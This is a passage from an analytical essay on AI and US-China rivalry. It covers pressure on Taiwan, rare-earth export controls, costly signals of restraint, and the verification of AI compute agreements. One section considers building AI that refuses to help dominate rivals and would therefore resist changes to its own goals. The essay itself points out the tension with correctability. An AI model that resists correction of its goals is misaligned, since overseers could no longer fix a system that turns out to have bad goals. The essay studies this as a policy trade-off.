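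Pressure on Taiwan short of war would harm China less than a war and be easier to reverse. It would still disrupt shipping near China's own ports and cut off the many ordinary chips China buys from Taiwan. It would also give the coalition's governments a clear reason to move production elsewhere while they still had time.

Sacks writes that China already comes close to this kind of pressure. Its ships are around Taiwan almost continuously, its exercises close off areas of sea and air for days, and in January 2026 a Chinese military drone entered Taiwan's airspace for the first time. He wants Washington to punish such acts instead of waiting for an invasion. If China diverted cargo ships bound for Taiwan, for example, he would have the United States increase naval operations in the South China Sea and strengthen its ties with China's rivals there. He also suggests missile deployments, sanctions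 and more export controls.

Those export controls would be the opposite of what the Chinese government wanted if it had started the inspections to get controls loosened. Sacks accepts that his approach could lead to a spiral of escalation, but he thinks doing nothing would teach Beijing that coercion works.

### Seizing the factories

An invader would probably get little from TSMC's plants, even if it captured them undamaged. The plants depend on lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, as the Stimson Center's *Semiconductor nationalism and the global chip supply chain* explains. They also need foreign spare parts, chemicals and software, chip designs from companies such as Nvidia, and thousands of engineers who might leave or refuse to work. Without these, output would fall quickly. A takeover with almost no fighting would be worth more to China, since the staff and the machines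 might survive it, but the coalition could still withhold parts and servicing.

Capturing Taiwan's chip plants is therefore more plausible as a bonus from an invasion launched for other reasons than as China's reason for invading. China would have to accept all the losses of an invasion, and the likely response would include sabotage of the plants. In 2021 Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed that Taiwan should threaten to destroy its own chipmaking machinery if China invaded. McKinney (2024) recalls in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence* that they meant the proposal to make war less likely.

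The threat to destroy Taiwan's chip factories makes sense against a government that wants to take them over. It makes much less sense against a government that wants to deny chips to the United States, because destroying the factories would help it do that.

### Shield or target

Taiwanese leaders sometimes say that the island's chips protect it, an idea known as the silicon shield. Defense Priorities' *Semiconductors are not a reason to defend Taiwan* (2024) describes the claim as being that China hesitates to invade because both it and the United States need the chips. This combines two separate deterrents, since China might fear losing its own supply and might also expect the United States to fight for its share.

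Export controls have weakened the first deterrent, which is why Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think the shield could become a target. AI may have strengthened the second. The Lowy Institute's *Chips made Taiwan indispensable AI can make it unstoppable* argues that if Taiwan were at the centre of the world's AI industry, threats against it would encourage other countries to defend it. Under a January 2026 trade agreement, Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in the American chip and AI industries. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* suggests that such ties could reinforce the shield.

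Some people in Washington do not want the shield to work. Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, fears that the investments will come to look like a bribe and draw the United States into a war with a nuclear-armed China over something of secondary importance to most Americans. If Beijing thinks his view will prevail, the second deterrent is weak too. Taipei seems to want the investment to go ahead while the United States remains dependent on Taiwan's chips. *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (Focus Taiwan, 2026) reports that when TSMC promised to invest another $100 billion in the United States in July, Taiwan's government said it would work to keep the most advanced technology in Taiwan.

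### How the incentive changes over time

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argued that cutting off Taiwan would hurt American AI less once TSMC's foreign plants could meet more of the demand, so a Chinese government that wanted to cut it off would have a reason to act sooner. They did not expect the United States to reach any meaningful independence from Taiwan before 2030.

China's own dependence also changes the result. The example below uses made-up numbers and assumes that Beijing cares equally about each percentage point of supply that the coalition loses and each point that China loses. The last column shows the difference between the two losses, before counting the damage from a conflict.

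| Situation | Coalition's new chips that come from Taiwan | China's new chips that come from Taiwan | China's relative gain from a cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No export controls | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Export controls, weak Chinese chipmaking | 90% | 50% | 40 |
| China supplies itself, coalition does not | 90% | 10% | 80 |
| Both mostly supply themselves | 40% | 10% | 30 |

China would be most tempted to put pressure on Taiwan if it stopped needing the island before the coalition did. According to the Taiwanese ministry's forecast, the coalition will still depend heavily on Taiwan in 2036, and China's chip industry will probably have improved a great deal by then. So for much of the next decade, China could gain more from waiting than it would lose as production moved abroad, which is a reason to doubt that its window for acting is about to close.

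Even a small American share of chip production might be enough for the most important projects if the industry grows. If world production doubled, a 15% share would equal 30% of today's output. Beijing should also worry less about falling behind as Chinese chips improve, so it would have less reason to want a cut-off. The worst case is probably one in which China can do without Taiwan's chips but American laboratories suddenly pull ahead, for instance because AI has taken over most of their research. Beijing would then lose little chip supply in a cut-off and would have a reason to act quickly.

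### The case that AI changes little

Sherry Hsiao argues in a Council on Foreign Relations article that the AI race is changing Taiwan's importance more for Washington than for Beijing. China's leaders wanted unification long before large language models existed, and Xi has tied his legacy to it. Chinese regulators are also considering whether to stop companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from having their advanced chips made at TSMC and other foreign manufacturers. Hsiao reasons that Beijing would not be preparing to do without TSMC's factories if it planned to seize them.

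She is right about capture. The same preparations would make denial cheaper, however, so they do not count against that motive.

The military argument is harder to answer. Sacks argues that there has been no full-scale war for more than seventy years because China has doubted that it could take Taiwan by force without unacceptable harm to itself. His analysis does not mention chips or AI, and seems no weaker for the omission. Even Powers-Riggs and Bresnick say that politics will matter most. They point to doubts about the Chinese military's readiness, corruption scandals in its ranks and a fragile economy, and they suspect that Beijing may think the excitement about AGI is overblown.

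Few Chinese sources in this debate connect the AI race with an attack on Taiwan. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick cite Chinese executives on the shortage of chips, but no Chinese official or strategist who treats the shortage as a reason to act against the island. Chinese military journals may contain such arguments, and a government planning to act for this reason would be unlikely to announce it. For now, though, the argument rests on what outsiders infer from China's interests.

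I think AI is more likely to affect the timing of a Chinese decision to use force against Taiwan than to cause one. If Beijing were already close to using force, it could decide not to wait because it believed American AI was about to transform the military balance. If it were not close, it would lose more from a war than it could gain in chips.

### Rare earths and other minerals

Restricting rare earth exports is a much safer way for China to hurt the coalition's supply chains. China refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, missiles and chipmaking. *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026) puts China's share of the rare earths needed for semiconductors at about 90%. Beijing can require a licence for each export, delay or refuse licences, and relax the controls when it gets what it wants.

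China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths in April 2025, in response to President Trump's tariffs. In October it added five more and extended its controls to goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, a method Washington had long used for chips. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea, China suspended the October measures for a year, along with an earlier ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) stresses that the April licences stayed in force.

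| Announced | What China restricted | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Dual-use goods for American military users | In force |
| 2024 | Gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| April 2025 | Seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium for powerful magnets | In force |
| October 2025 | Five more rare earths, some processing equipment, battery materials and foreign goods with Chinese content | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

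The pressure won concessions. In July 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked the renewed sale of Nvidia's H20 chips to a deal over rare-earth magnets. In November, under a deal with China, Washington cut its tariffs on Chinese goods by ten percentage points and suspended for a year a rule extending the entity list to companies at least half-owned by those already on it. Washington had issued that rule ten days before China announced its October controls. Minerals were not the only reason for these concessions, since Nvidia had also lobbied for the H20 decision and China made other promises in the November deal.

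China's mineral export controls have not stopped the coalition from tightening its chip controls. On 9 November 2026, Beijing extended its suspension of new rare earth controls, and the American rule on remote access to chips took effect ten days later. China could have retaliated by letting the gallium ban return at the end of the month, but it extended that suspension too. A Chinese trade researcher quoted in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) called this a sign of goodwill. Both extensions last only two months, and the two governments are still negotiating a longer trade deal, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Beijing may be saving the threat of renewed controls for those talks.

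Each use of the threat also gives other countries a reason to open mines and refineries, and Pax Silica exists largely for that purpose. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick expect China's economic leverage to decline over time, which would bring Taiwan both benefits and risks. Beijing has little reason to try inspecting ships while it can win concessions by delaying export licences. If the coalition no longer needed Chinese minerals, Beijing would lose the safest of its options.

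## Promises of restraint and why they are hard to believe

The coalition could try to prevent sabotage and war by promising never to use a lead in AI to destroy its rivals. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States might get its rivals to believe such a promise. By restraint they mean a state's choice not to threaten its rivals' survival even if AI gave it the power to do so. (The word has an older meaning in American foreign policy. In CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* it means avoiding military commitments abroad and concentrating on the economy at home.)

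A state could also reassure its rivals by slowing down or by keeping AI capabilities roughly even, so that it never gained the power to dominate them. Patell and Guest leave those options aside. They say governments should weigh restraint against the other options, but they don't claim it is better.

### Why a promise made today may not last

A state that gains a decisive strategic advantage may no longer care about penalties that would deter it now. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. Losing a trillion dollars would badly hurt the United States today, but it might be a small loss if AI had multiplied the country's economy several times over. The penalty for breaking a promise of restraint therefore has to be large enough to matter to the United States after it has gained the advantage.

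Leaders also change, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. A government may intend to leave its rivals alone and then lose an election, or its members may want more as dominance comes within reach. No American official has ever held the power that dominance in AI would bring, so a rival has no record to judge by and may assume the worst.

### Four kinds of costly signal

A costly signal is an action that shows a state's intentions because a state with other intentions would not want to bear the cost. Patell and Guest use political scientist Kai Quek's classification, which sorts these signals by when the state bears the cost and whether its later behaviour affects that cost.

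| Signal | When the state pays | Example | Could it make an aggressive state hold back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that it would be embarrassing to break | Yes, if the penalty is large enough |
| Sunk costs | At once, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops in a crisis | No |
| Instalment costs | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a nuclear base in an ally's territory | No |
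| Reducible costs | At once, but it recovers some of the cost by doing what it said | Building bomb shelters, which reduce losses in a war | Yes, if the cost is large enough |

In the last three examples, states wanted to show they would fight. It is harder for a state to show that it will hold back. A simplified version of Patell and Guest's model illustrates this. The leading state is either restrained or aggressive, and only its government knows which. It sends a signal, and the rival decides whether to attack. If the rival waits, the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage and chooses whether to use it. Suppose a preventive war would leave each side worse off by 20. If the leader used its advantage, the rival would lose 100, while an aggressive leader would gain 100 and a restrained one would gain nothing.

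Suppose the rival will attack unless the leader bears a sunk cost. A restrained leader would accept a cost of up to 20 to avoid the war. An aggressive leader would accept up to 120, because it would also get to dominate its rival later. Any cost high enough to deter the aggressive leader is therefore far too high for the restrained one. Instalment costs fail for the same reason, since the leader bears them whether or not it keeps its word.

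A state that ties its hands accepts a penalty that applies only if it breaks its promise. If the penalty is at least 100, even an aggressive leader gains nothing by using its advantage, so the rival can safely wait without knowing which kind of leader it faces. The promise reveals the leader's intentions only in the unusual case where an aggressive leader fears the rival catching up so much that it would rather fight at once than hold an advantage it could not use.

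A penalty that large is hard to find. The usual one is damage to a government's reputation, but American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, especially if the United States gained from it. Foreign governments mostly punish broken promises by refusing to cooperate later, which would matter little to a country that could dominate them. Patell and Guest think some penalty would remain, because the United States would give up the chance to prosper as a country that others admire, but they doubt this would be enough. With reducible costs, the state loses something material, so the penalty doesn't depend on anyone's disapproval, but in the example the state would have to put at least 100 at risk.

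The model may understate how far sunk costs can make a promise of restraint believable, because it treats the state as one person who can lie without difficulty. A democratic government would find it difficult to fake restraint for years, because it would have to persuade legislators to spend money on the pretence while hiding its real plans from them and from foreign spies. But a later government could still break a promise that its predecessor meant sincerely. In the example, a rival should still attack if it completely believed the current government but saw more than a 20% chance of an aggressive successor.

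### Removing the option

The United States could instead try to make itself unable to dominate its rivals. Patell and Guest call an action that does this a foreclosure guarantee. American developers might build AI without the abilities that domination would require, such as designing new superweapons, or build AI that has those abilities but refuses to use them for domination. A rival that was sure of such a guarantee would no longer need to fear American intentions.

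Nobody knows how to guarantee that an AI model won't contribute to military power. Developers cannot reliably make models refuse requests, and dangerous abilities tend to develop alongside useful ones. Even a model that refused all military work could make scientific discoveries that engineers then turned into weapons. Blocking those discoveries would mean giving up a lot of valuable research.

AI also helps to build its successors, so each system would have to refuse to work on a new one that lacked the same guarantee. AI built this way would resist changes to its own goals. Safety researchers generally want AI that accepts such changes, because people need to be able to correct a system that turns out to have bad goals. A government could also use the same method to lock in principles much worse than respect for other countries.

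Finally, the rival would have to believe that the models it knew about were safe and that there were no others. Checking for secret models might mean tracking large amounts of compute across the United States.

### Measures that Washington could take soon

Patell and Guest suggest combining several weaker measures, each of which would give foreign officials a little evidence. The simplest is diplomacy. Assurances are easy to give, but regular meetings would let American officials repeat them as governments changed and find out whether foreign officials believed them. American officials could also draw attention to uses of AI that would benefit both countries, such as curing diseases.

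A Chinese official could compare what Americans say at those meetings with what they say elsewhere. In 2026 the comparison was not very reassuring. The US National Defense Strategy says that "a decent peace" is possible on terms that China can accept, but even this mild assurance has opponents at home. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank in Virginia, complained that the claim was "quite without substance". And in January Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced a strategy to "accelerate America's military AI dominance", according to Quaranto, who writes about peacebuilding.

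Rivals also judge American promises of restraint by what the United States does. CSIS notes that the first year of President Trump's second term included overseas raids and threats to seize land. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller advises governments to expect their actions to matter more than their words when the two conflict. He adds that a bad reputation changes slowly because foreign observers can nearly always find something that confirms their suspicions. A few months of American restraint would therefore probably not change many minds in Beijing.

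**Rules for models.** AI developers write documents, often called model specifications or constitutions, that describe how they want a model to behave. Patell and Guest propose that these documents also tell models to respect other countries' sovereignty, which the United States has already promised to do in the UN Charter. The US government could also set rules for its own use of AI, such as audits and limits on who may use a model without these restrictions. Chinese officials could read the published documents and test the public models. But they could not see what a military version would do, and anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo much of its safety training.

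The president could appoint military and political leaders with a record of caution about using force. Foreign analysts could easily check that record by studying the officials' past speeches and decisions. But they would learn little from it about who will hold those posts in five years, or how the same people would behave with far more power.

The Pentagon protects its most sensitive weapons through Special Access Programs. For some of these programmes, the defence secretary can limit reports to a few senior members of Congress and their staff. Patell and Guest suggest ending that limit for weapons developed with AI. The Pentagon could also declare that it would use such weapons only in response to aggression. Foreign governments could read the new rules but still would not see the weapons.

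The US constitution requires Congress to approve a war, but presidents have often ordered limited attacks without asking. When they do, the War Powers Resolution requires them to report to Congress within 48 hours and end hostilities within 60 days. Government lawyers decided that the 2011 air strikes in Libya did not count as hostilities, and the Trump administration held that it needed no approval to bomb Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. Patell and Guest want a law that at least requires the president to consult Congress before a first strike, meaning an attack designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation.

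Such a law would need careful wording. A 2014 bill applied to combat operations involving members of the armed forces if the operations lasted more than a week, or the president expected them to. An attack by AI systems might involve no soldiers and end within hours. The United States could also attack covertly, and the president may then tell only eight congressional leaders, or report afterwards. Chinese officials could follow the debate in Congress and watch whether presidents obeyed the law. A vote to limit the president would be better evidence than a speech, because it would need the support of hundreds of politicians. But given the precedents from Libya and Iran, a cautious observer would doubt that the law would restrain presidents.

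### Deposits, shields and automatic penalties

Patell and Guest also describe three much more speculative measures. They think the United States is very unlikely to accept any of them today, and they are not sure it should.

In an escrow arrangement, the United States would hand valuable assets to a third party and lose them if it broke its promise. If it got them back on a fixed date, it could wait until then to break the promise. Patell and Guest therefore suggest depositing AI chips in a country that the United States does not control. American developers could keep using the chips remotely, while the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. Money might matter little to a country with very powerful AI, so they also mention depositing prized historical artefacts, which AI could not make more abundant.

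Chips deposited with a host would be unusually easy for a rival to check, because its officials could visit the site and count them. The rival would still have to worry that the United States might use its new power to take the chips back, though that would mean striking the host and the rival at the same moment, which would be harder than striking the rival alone. The coalition also wants to keep control of advanced chips, and the deposit would give the host control of one of the coalition's main sources of power.

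Active shields are weapons that can work only in defence, an idea that Patell and Guest take from the engineer Eric Drexler. A missile might stay locked until its sensors detected an enemy attack. Either side might have reason to fool the sensors, the owner to unlock the missile and the enemy to keep it locked. A missile that switches itself off when it enters a rival's airspace would be simpler, because it would only have to track its own location. Foreign inspectors could examine such a missile, but they would also need to know that nobody could remove the lock and that most of the American arsenal had one, since a few shields among many ordinary weapons would not reassure a rival.

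Under automatic degradation, evidence of an American first strike would trigger a penalty, such as cutting the power to important military data centres. The closest precedent is the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Under it, if one participant complained of a serious violation, UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A rival would want to inspect the switch that cut the power and the sensors that controlled it. Washington would worry about a false alarm, or about an enemy faking an American attack to shut down the data centres.

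### Why partial reassurance may be enough

These measures look inadequate if a rival is certain of American dominance, but real governments are much less certain. They may doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one to destroy them.

These doubts make reassurance easier. In the earlier example, the rival attacks if it sees more than a 20% chance that the leader will dominate it. If it is sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage, Washington has to convince it that the chance of misuse is below 20%. Now suppose the rival thinks there is a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible and, if it is, a 60% chance that the United States will get it. If the rival also puts the chance of misuse at 80%, the overall risk is 24% and it attacks. If Washington convinces it that the chance of misuse is 60%, the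 overall risk falls to 18% and it does not attack.

The coalition's advantage might also be temporary. A rival that expected to catch up in a few years would need a guarantee only until then.

A measure can also backfire by making dominance seem more likely. A rival might take new rules for AI-designed weapons as a sign that the Pentagon expects to have such weapons soon. If the measure that lowered the chance of misuse to 60% also raised the rival's estimate of the chance that a decisive advantage is possible from 50% to 70%, the overall risk would be about 25%, slightly worse than before. Patell and Guest expect the benefits to outweigh this harm, because a rule change is weak evidence of a breakthrough. That seems reasonable, since some American companies already openly predict an overwhelming advantage.

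### Two strategies that rely less on promises

Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy would prepare the United States to withstand a rival's breakthrough, which could reduce the danger even if neither side trusts the other. The strategy is inspired by developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. It would not slow AI development, and it would keep as many options open as possible for a world with advanced AI.

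A more resilient and less nervous United States would reassure China somewhat, but China would still have to protect itself against American progress. Mueller points out that most measures to protect an AI industry from attack provide little offensive power, so they should not frighten a rival much. But he notes that a state cannot maximise both protection and the vulnerability that reassures others.

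In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes a narrower promise than Patell and Guest's, in which the United States and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI projects. Washington would also use new AI capabilities with restraint, gather better intelligence on foreign AI, keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind, and prepare American society for attacks and accidents involving AI. Mazarr calls this strategy Resilient Equilibrium and considers resilience its most important part.

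He thinks this would be enough because he expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and unevenly. AI might become superhuman at some tasks long before others, and new discoveries would take years to test and manufacture. In that case, there would be no single moment when one country could dominate the rest. He worries more about a series of smaller disasters, such as a terrorist using AI to make a pathogen, which the two governments could work together to prevent.

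Mazarr says his strategy could also absorb the shock of a more sudden advance, but it would be much less reassuring then, because a promise not to attack AI projects does not protect the laggard from whatever the leader's project produces. His strategy also fits awkwardly with the coalition's. He wants the United States to avoid falling decisively behind, which it could do even if China were roughly equal, but the coalition's advocates want more. In the chapter "The Free World Must Prevail" of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner calls for a "healthy lead" for democratic allies, partly so that they have time to be careful. To be reassured, a Chinese official would have to believe that the coalition needed the lead for safety and would never use it for anything worse.

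### A promise that many governments must keep

Patell and Guest write only about the United States. In a coalition, more governments could break the promise. If ten members each had AI powerful enough to threaten China, and each had an independent 98% chance of keeping its word, there would be an 18% chance that at least one would break it. The promise would also have to survive elections in every democratic member.

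Allies could make the promise more believable if they had real control over how the coalition used its AI. If all ten governments had to agree before anyone could use it against a rival, one cautious member could stop the rest. Mueller suggests that even a group that excluded China might reassure Beijing if the allies seemed likely to moderate American behaviour. The allies have no such power today. American companies build the leading models, and Pax Silica's members share neither models nor compute, so the allies could criticise Washington for breaking its word but could not prevent it from doing so.

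For now, a promise of restraint would depend mostly on American politics. A new president can replace officials and rewrite Pentagon directives. A law is harder to reverse because Congress has to agree, and it would probably be the strongest commitment Washington could make without a treaty. Even treaties do not always last. In 2002 the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited missile defences, leaving Russia without that agreement.

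### Would restraint give up too much?

One objection is that the United States should not make concessions to its adversaries. A coalition that promised never to threaten their survival would lose some leverage and might get nothing in return. Patell and Guest reply that restraint would serve American interests by making a preventive war less likely, since such a war would do the United States great harm even if it won. During the Cold War, Washington sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep relations with Moscow stable, even though this made it less able to win a nuclear war.

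Patell and Guest's reply is convincing when applied to the power to destroy a rival, which the United States could give up while keeping most of its other advantages. It could still defend its allies, restrict chip exports and decide which countries to share its technology with. But Patell and Guest recognise that a rival might use the threat of war to demand further commitments, and they do not settle which demands would be reasonable.

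Patell and Guest focus on sovereignty, but China's leaders would probably also want a promise that the coalition would not try to remove the Communist Party from power. This may be the hardest demand to meet, since many people in democracies would object to protecting an authoritarian government. Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991" makes the problem worse, because the Soviet state collapsed without a foreign invasion. A promise that ruled out only conquest would still allow such a collapse, which is much of what Beijing fears.

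## Transparency, verification and shared safety institutions

A rival that does not believe the coalition's promises might still believe evidence about what the coalition is building. Developers and governments can disclose some of that evidence voluntarily. Verification goes further by letting one state check whether another is keeping its commitments. Voluntary disclosure is already common, but no government has yet accepted limits on its AI that a rival could verify.

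### What developers disclose

The leading American laboratories publish safety reports on most of their major models, describing the tests they ran and any dangerous abilities they found. Some also let outside evaluators, such as the British government's AI Security Institute, test models before release. A 2025 California law requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

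Chinese officials can learn from this what a public model can do, but they learn much less about the internal and military models they have most reason to fear. An outside evaluator helps only if the rival trusts it, and Beijing has little reason to trust a British government agency.

### The risks of openness

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it endangers the state, and that sometimes no arrangement does both. One of their cases is Iraq in the 1990s, where American intelligence used the UN weapons inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed some of those services.

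If AI developers disclose how they train and test a model, they could help a rival catch up. Details of their buildings and power supplies could help it plan an attack, and Soviet officials feared that inspections under the Baruch Plan would do the same. Openness could make Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) more stable by helping a rival tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one, but it would also make sabotage easier.

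A partial solution is to tell inspectors only whether a rule has been kept. In the late 1990s, American, Russian and UN nuclear experts worked on instruments that could measure a warhead and display only a pass or a fail. An equivalent for AI would confirm that a data centre had stayed within a limit without revealing the model or its training data.

### What a verifier has to prove

If the United States and China agreed to notify each other before any very large training run, China would have to know that declared American data centres were following the rule and that there were no undeclared ones.

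The rule would also have to refer to something measurable. "We're not gonna get some big memo once we reach AGI," said David Edelman, a former White House official now at MIT, in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026). Compute is the usual choice because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count.

Hidden chips are the harder problem. An inventory that missed 1% of the 16 million H100 equivalents in Epoch AI's estimate would leave out 160,000. If each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 18 days, but a run of 10²⁸ would take almost five years. The smaller run is the size that would trigger an export licence under China's draft rules. A high limit on the size of training runs is therefore much easier to verify than a low one, although better algorithms would gradually make runs below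 the limit more dangerous.

### Counting chips and inspecting data centres

A verifier could start counting chips at the factory and compare TSMC's output with the number of chips in declared data centres. Smuggled chips, older chips and Huawei's own production would leave gaps in the count.

Electricity use can help to fill gaps in chip counts. Edelman notes that the industry now describes data centres by the power they need rather than by the number of chips they hold. With cooling, the 160,000 missing chips would use roughly 220 megawatts, which would be hard to hide at one site. Split among 20 sites, they would use only about 11 megawatts at each, which is as much as a large factory can use.

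Inspectors at a declared site could examine a random sample of chips rather than every one. If the owner had tampered with 5% of the chips, a sample of 60 would have a 95% chance of including at least one tampered chip. If the owner had tampered with only 0.1%, the inspectors would need a sample of about 3,000 for the same chance.

They would also want to know what the chips had been doing. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a method for checking this. Each chip occasionally stores a digital fingerprint of the model it is training. The developer keeps records of the whole training run, and inspectors later repeat randomly chosen parts of it to see whether they get matching fingerprints. A developer that had secretly trained a second model would have fingerprints it could not explain. The inspectors could repeat the training on computers inside the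 developer's building, so the model would never leave.

### Mechanisms built into hardware

A trusted server can help verify a chip's location by sending it a coded challenge that only that chip can answer and timing the response. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that responds within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres from the server. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built location software that customers could choose to install.

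Other proposals would monitor the computation itself. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) suggests putting a second processor beside each AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure, to check that the chip follows agreed rules. The enclosure would have to withstand the owner country's intelligence service, which might have years to try to break into it.

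Each side would also have to trust hardware that the other made. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chips, after American lawmakers proposed tracking exported chips. China would have even less reason to trust American monitors on American chips inside American data centres. Both countries would more easily accept separate monitoring devices that they had helped to design.

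In a 2025 RAND report, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues propose combining six largely independent verification methods: security features in the chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to them, and three methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. If each had a 50% chance of missing a violation, they would all miss it less than 2% of the time. But a secret data centre of unmonitored chips would escape all three technical methods. The other three would then all miss it about 12% of the time, and probably more where whistleblowers risk prison.

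| Method | What it could show | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Production and sales records | How many chips exist and who bought them | Usable now, with large gaps for smuggled and older chips |
| Satellite images and power data | Where large data centres are | Usable now, but cannot show what the computers are doing |
| Site inspections | Whether declared chips are present | Could start soon if governments agreed on access |
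| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Software exists, but a determined owner might defeat it |
| Repeating parts of a training run | Whether records of the run are honest | Worked out on paper, unproven between hostile states |
| Tamper-resistant monitors | Whether a chip is following agreed rules | Still in development |

Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI, but that engineers have yet to build or properly test many of the necessary tools. Even with those tools, compute limits would not cover everything a rival worries about. Inspectors cannot tell from a chip count whether a person approves each strike by an AI-guided weapon, because a software change can add or remove that step.

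### Safety institutes and scientific bodies

No existing international AI body can carry out inspections. In November 2024 the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya and the European Union founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which brings together government bodies that test AI. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members, which do not include China, compare methods and have tested models together.

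China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese experts launched in Paris in February 2025. It links existing institutions, including Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025), Singer, Elmgren and Guest found that its main job was to represent China in international discussions, not to test models domestically. It is therefore a useful contact, but foreigners cannot learn much from it about what Chinese laboratories are doing.

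Scientists have gone further than governments in describing what an agreement might contain. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together prominent Chinese and Western researchers since 2023. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on red lines that included AI copying or improving itself without human approval, and AI helping people build weapons of mass destruction. They spoke only for themselves, but their statement shows experts from both sides can agree on specific wording.

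The United Nations has the widest membership. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In February 2026 it approved the panel's members by 117 votes to two, with the United States voting against. Like WAICO, the panel and the dialogue deal only with civilian AI, so neither could reassure a government that fears a military breakthrough.

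### Including China

One argument for including China is that no country can keep out certain dangers by itself. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University gives the example of a malfunctioning AI system that another government mistakes for a deliberate attack. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026), a newsletter's survey of Chinese opinion, she considers a sweeping agreement unrealistic. She prefers narrow work on shared risks, such as exchanges on model testing and joint exercises for AI emergencies.

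Regular contact also gives officials someone to call, and it would help them learn before a crisis what the other side means by words such as "incident" and "control". In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society suggests that Washington consider letting China share in defensive uses of AI that protect critical infrastructure. This would directly address China's complaint about Project Glasswing, but it would also give a rival information about software flaws that it could exploit.

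That kind of leakage is the main security argument against including China. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, compares areas of research by how far cooperation could advance dangerous abilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner a chance to do harm. It finds verification methods and shared protocols relatively suitable for cooperation. By the same reasoning, a joint study of how to make a model better at finding software flaws would be a poor choice, even if its purpose were defensive.

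The two governments also disagree about who should write the rules. During the Beijing summit in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Washington would use "US best practices, US values" and "roll those out to the world", according to Newswav's *US and China discuss AI guardrails in Beijing talks*. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote that China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States had defined alone. She wants both sides to share incident reports and testing methods, and she wants developing countries included. A deal between the two powers might not satisfy those countries or America's allies.

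Adding China would probably slow the safety network, because its members would have to agree on tests with a government that many of them see as a threat. Chinese experts see American suspicion as the obstacle. Zhang Linghan, a law professor quoted in People's Daily Online's *AI for good* (2026), says the abuse of security concerns has badly damaged trust and made it harder to cooperate on security standards and risk assessment. Keeping the network for friendly countries and talking to China separately, which is roughly what the United States did in 2026, avoids some of these problems.

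### The Beijing summit, May 2026

Fudan University traces the official US-China talks on AI to a meeting between Presidents Xi and Biden in San Francisco in November 2023. The two governments held a formal session on AI in May 2024, and later that year their leaders agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. There were no further formal talks on AI risks for two years.

Mythos helped revive them. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes in the DigiChina collection that Chinese officials at first suspected the model was hype or an excuse to restrict access. They later came to fear such models, which gave Beijing a reason to discuss misuse and crisis communication.

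During President Trump's summit in Beijing from 13 to 15 May, Bessent said the two sides would set up a protocol of best practices to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). He added that keeping the American lead was "of utmost importance" and was the reason Beijing wanted to talk. A Chinese official could take this as confirmation that the United States saw the talks as a product of its superiority, not an alternative to it.

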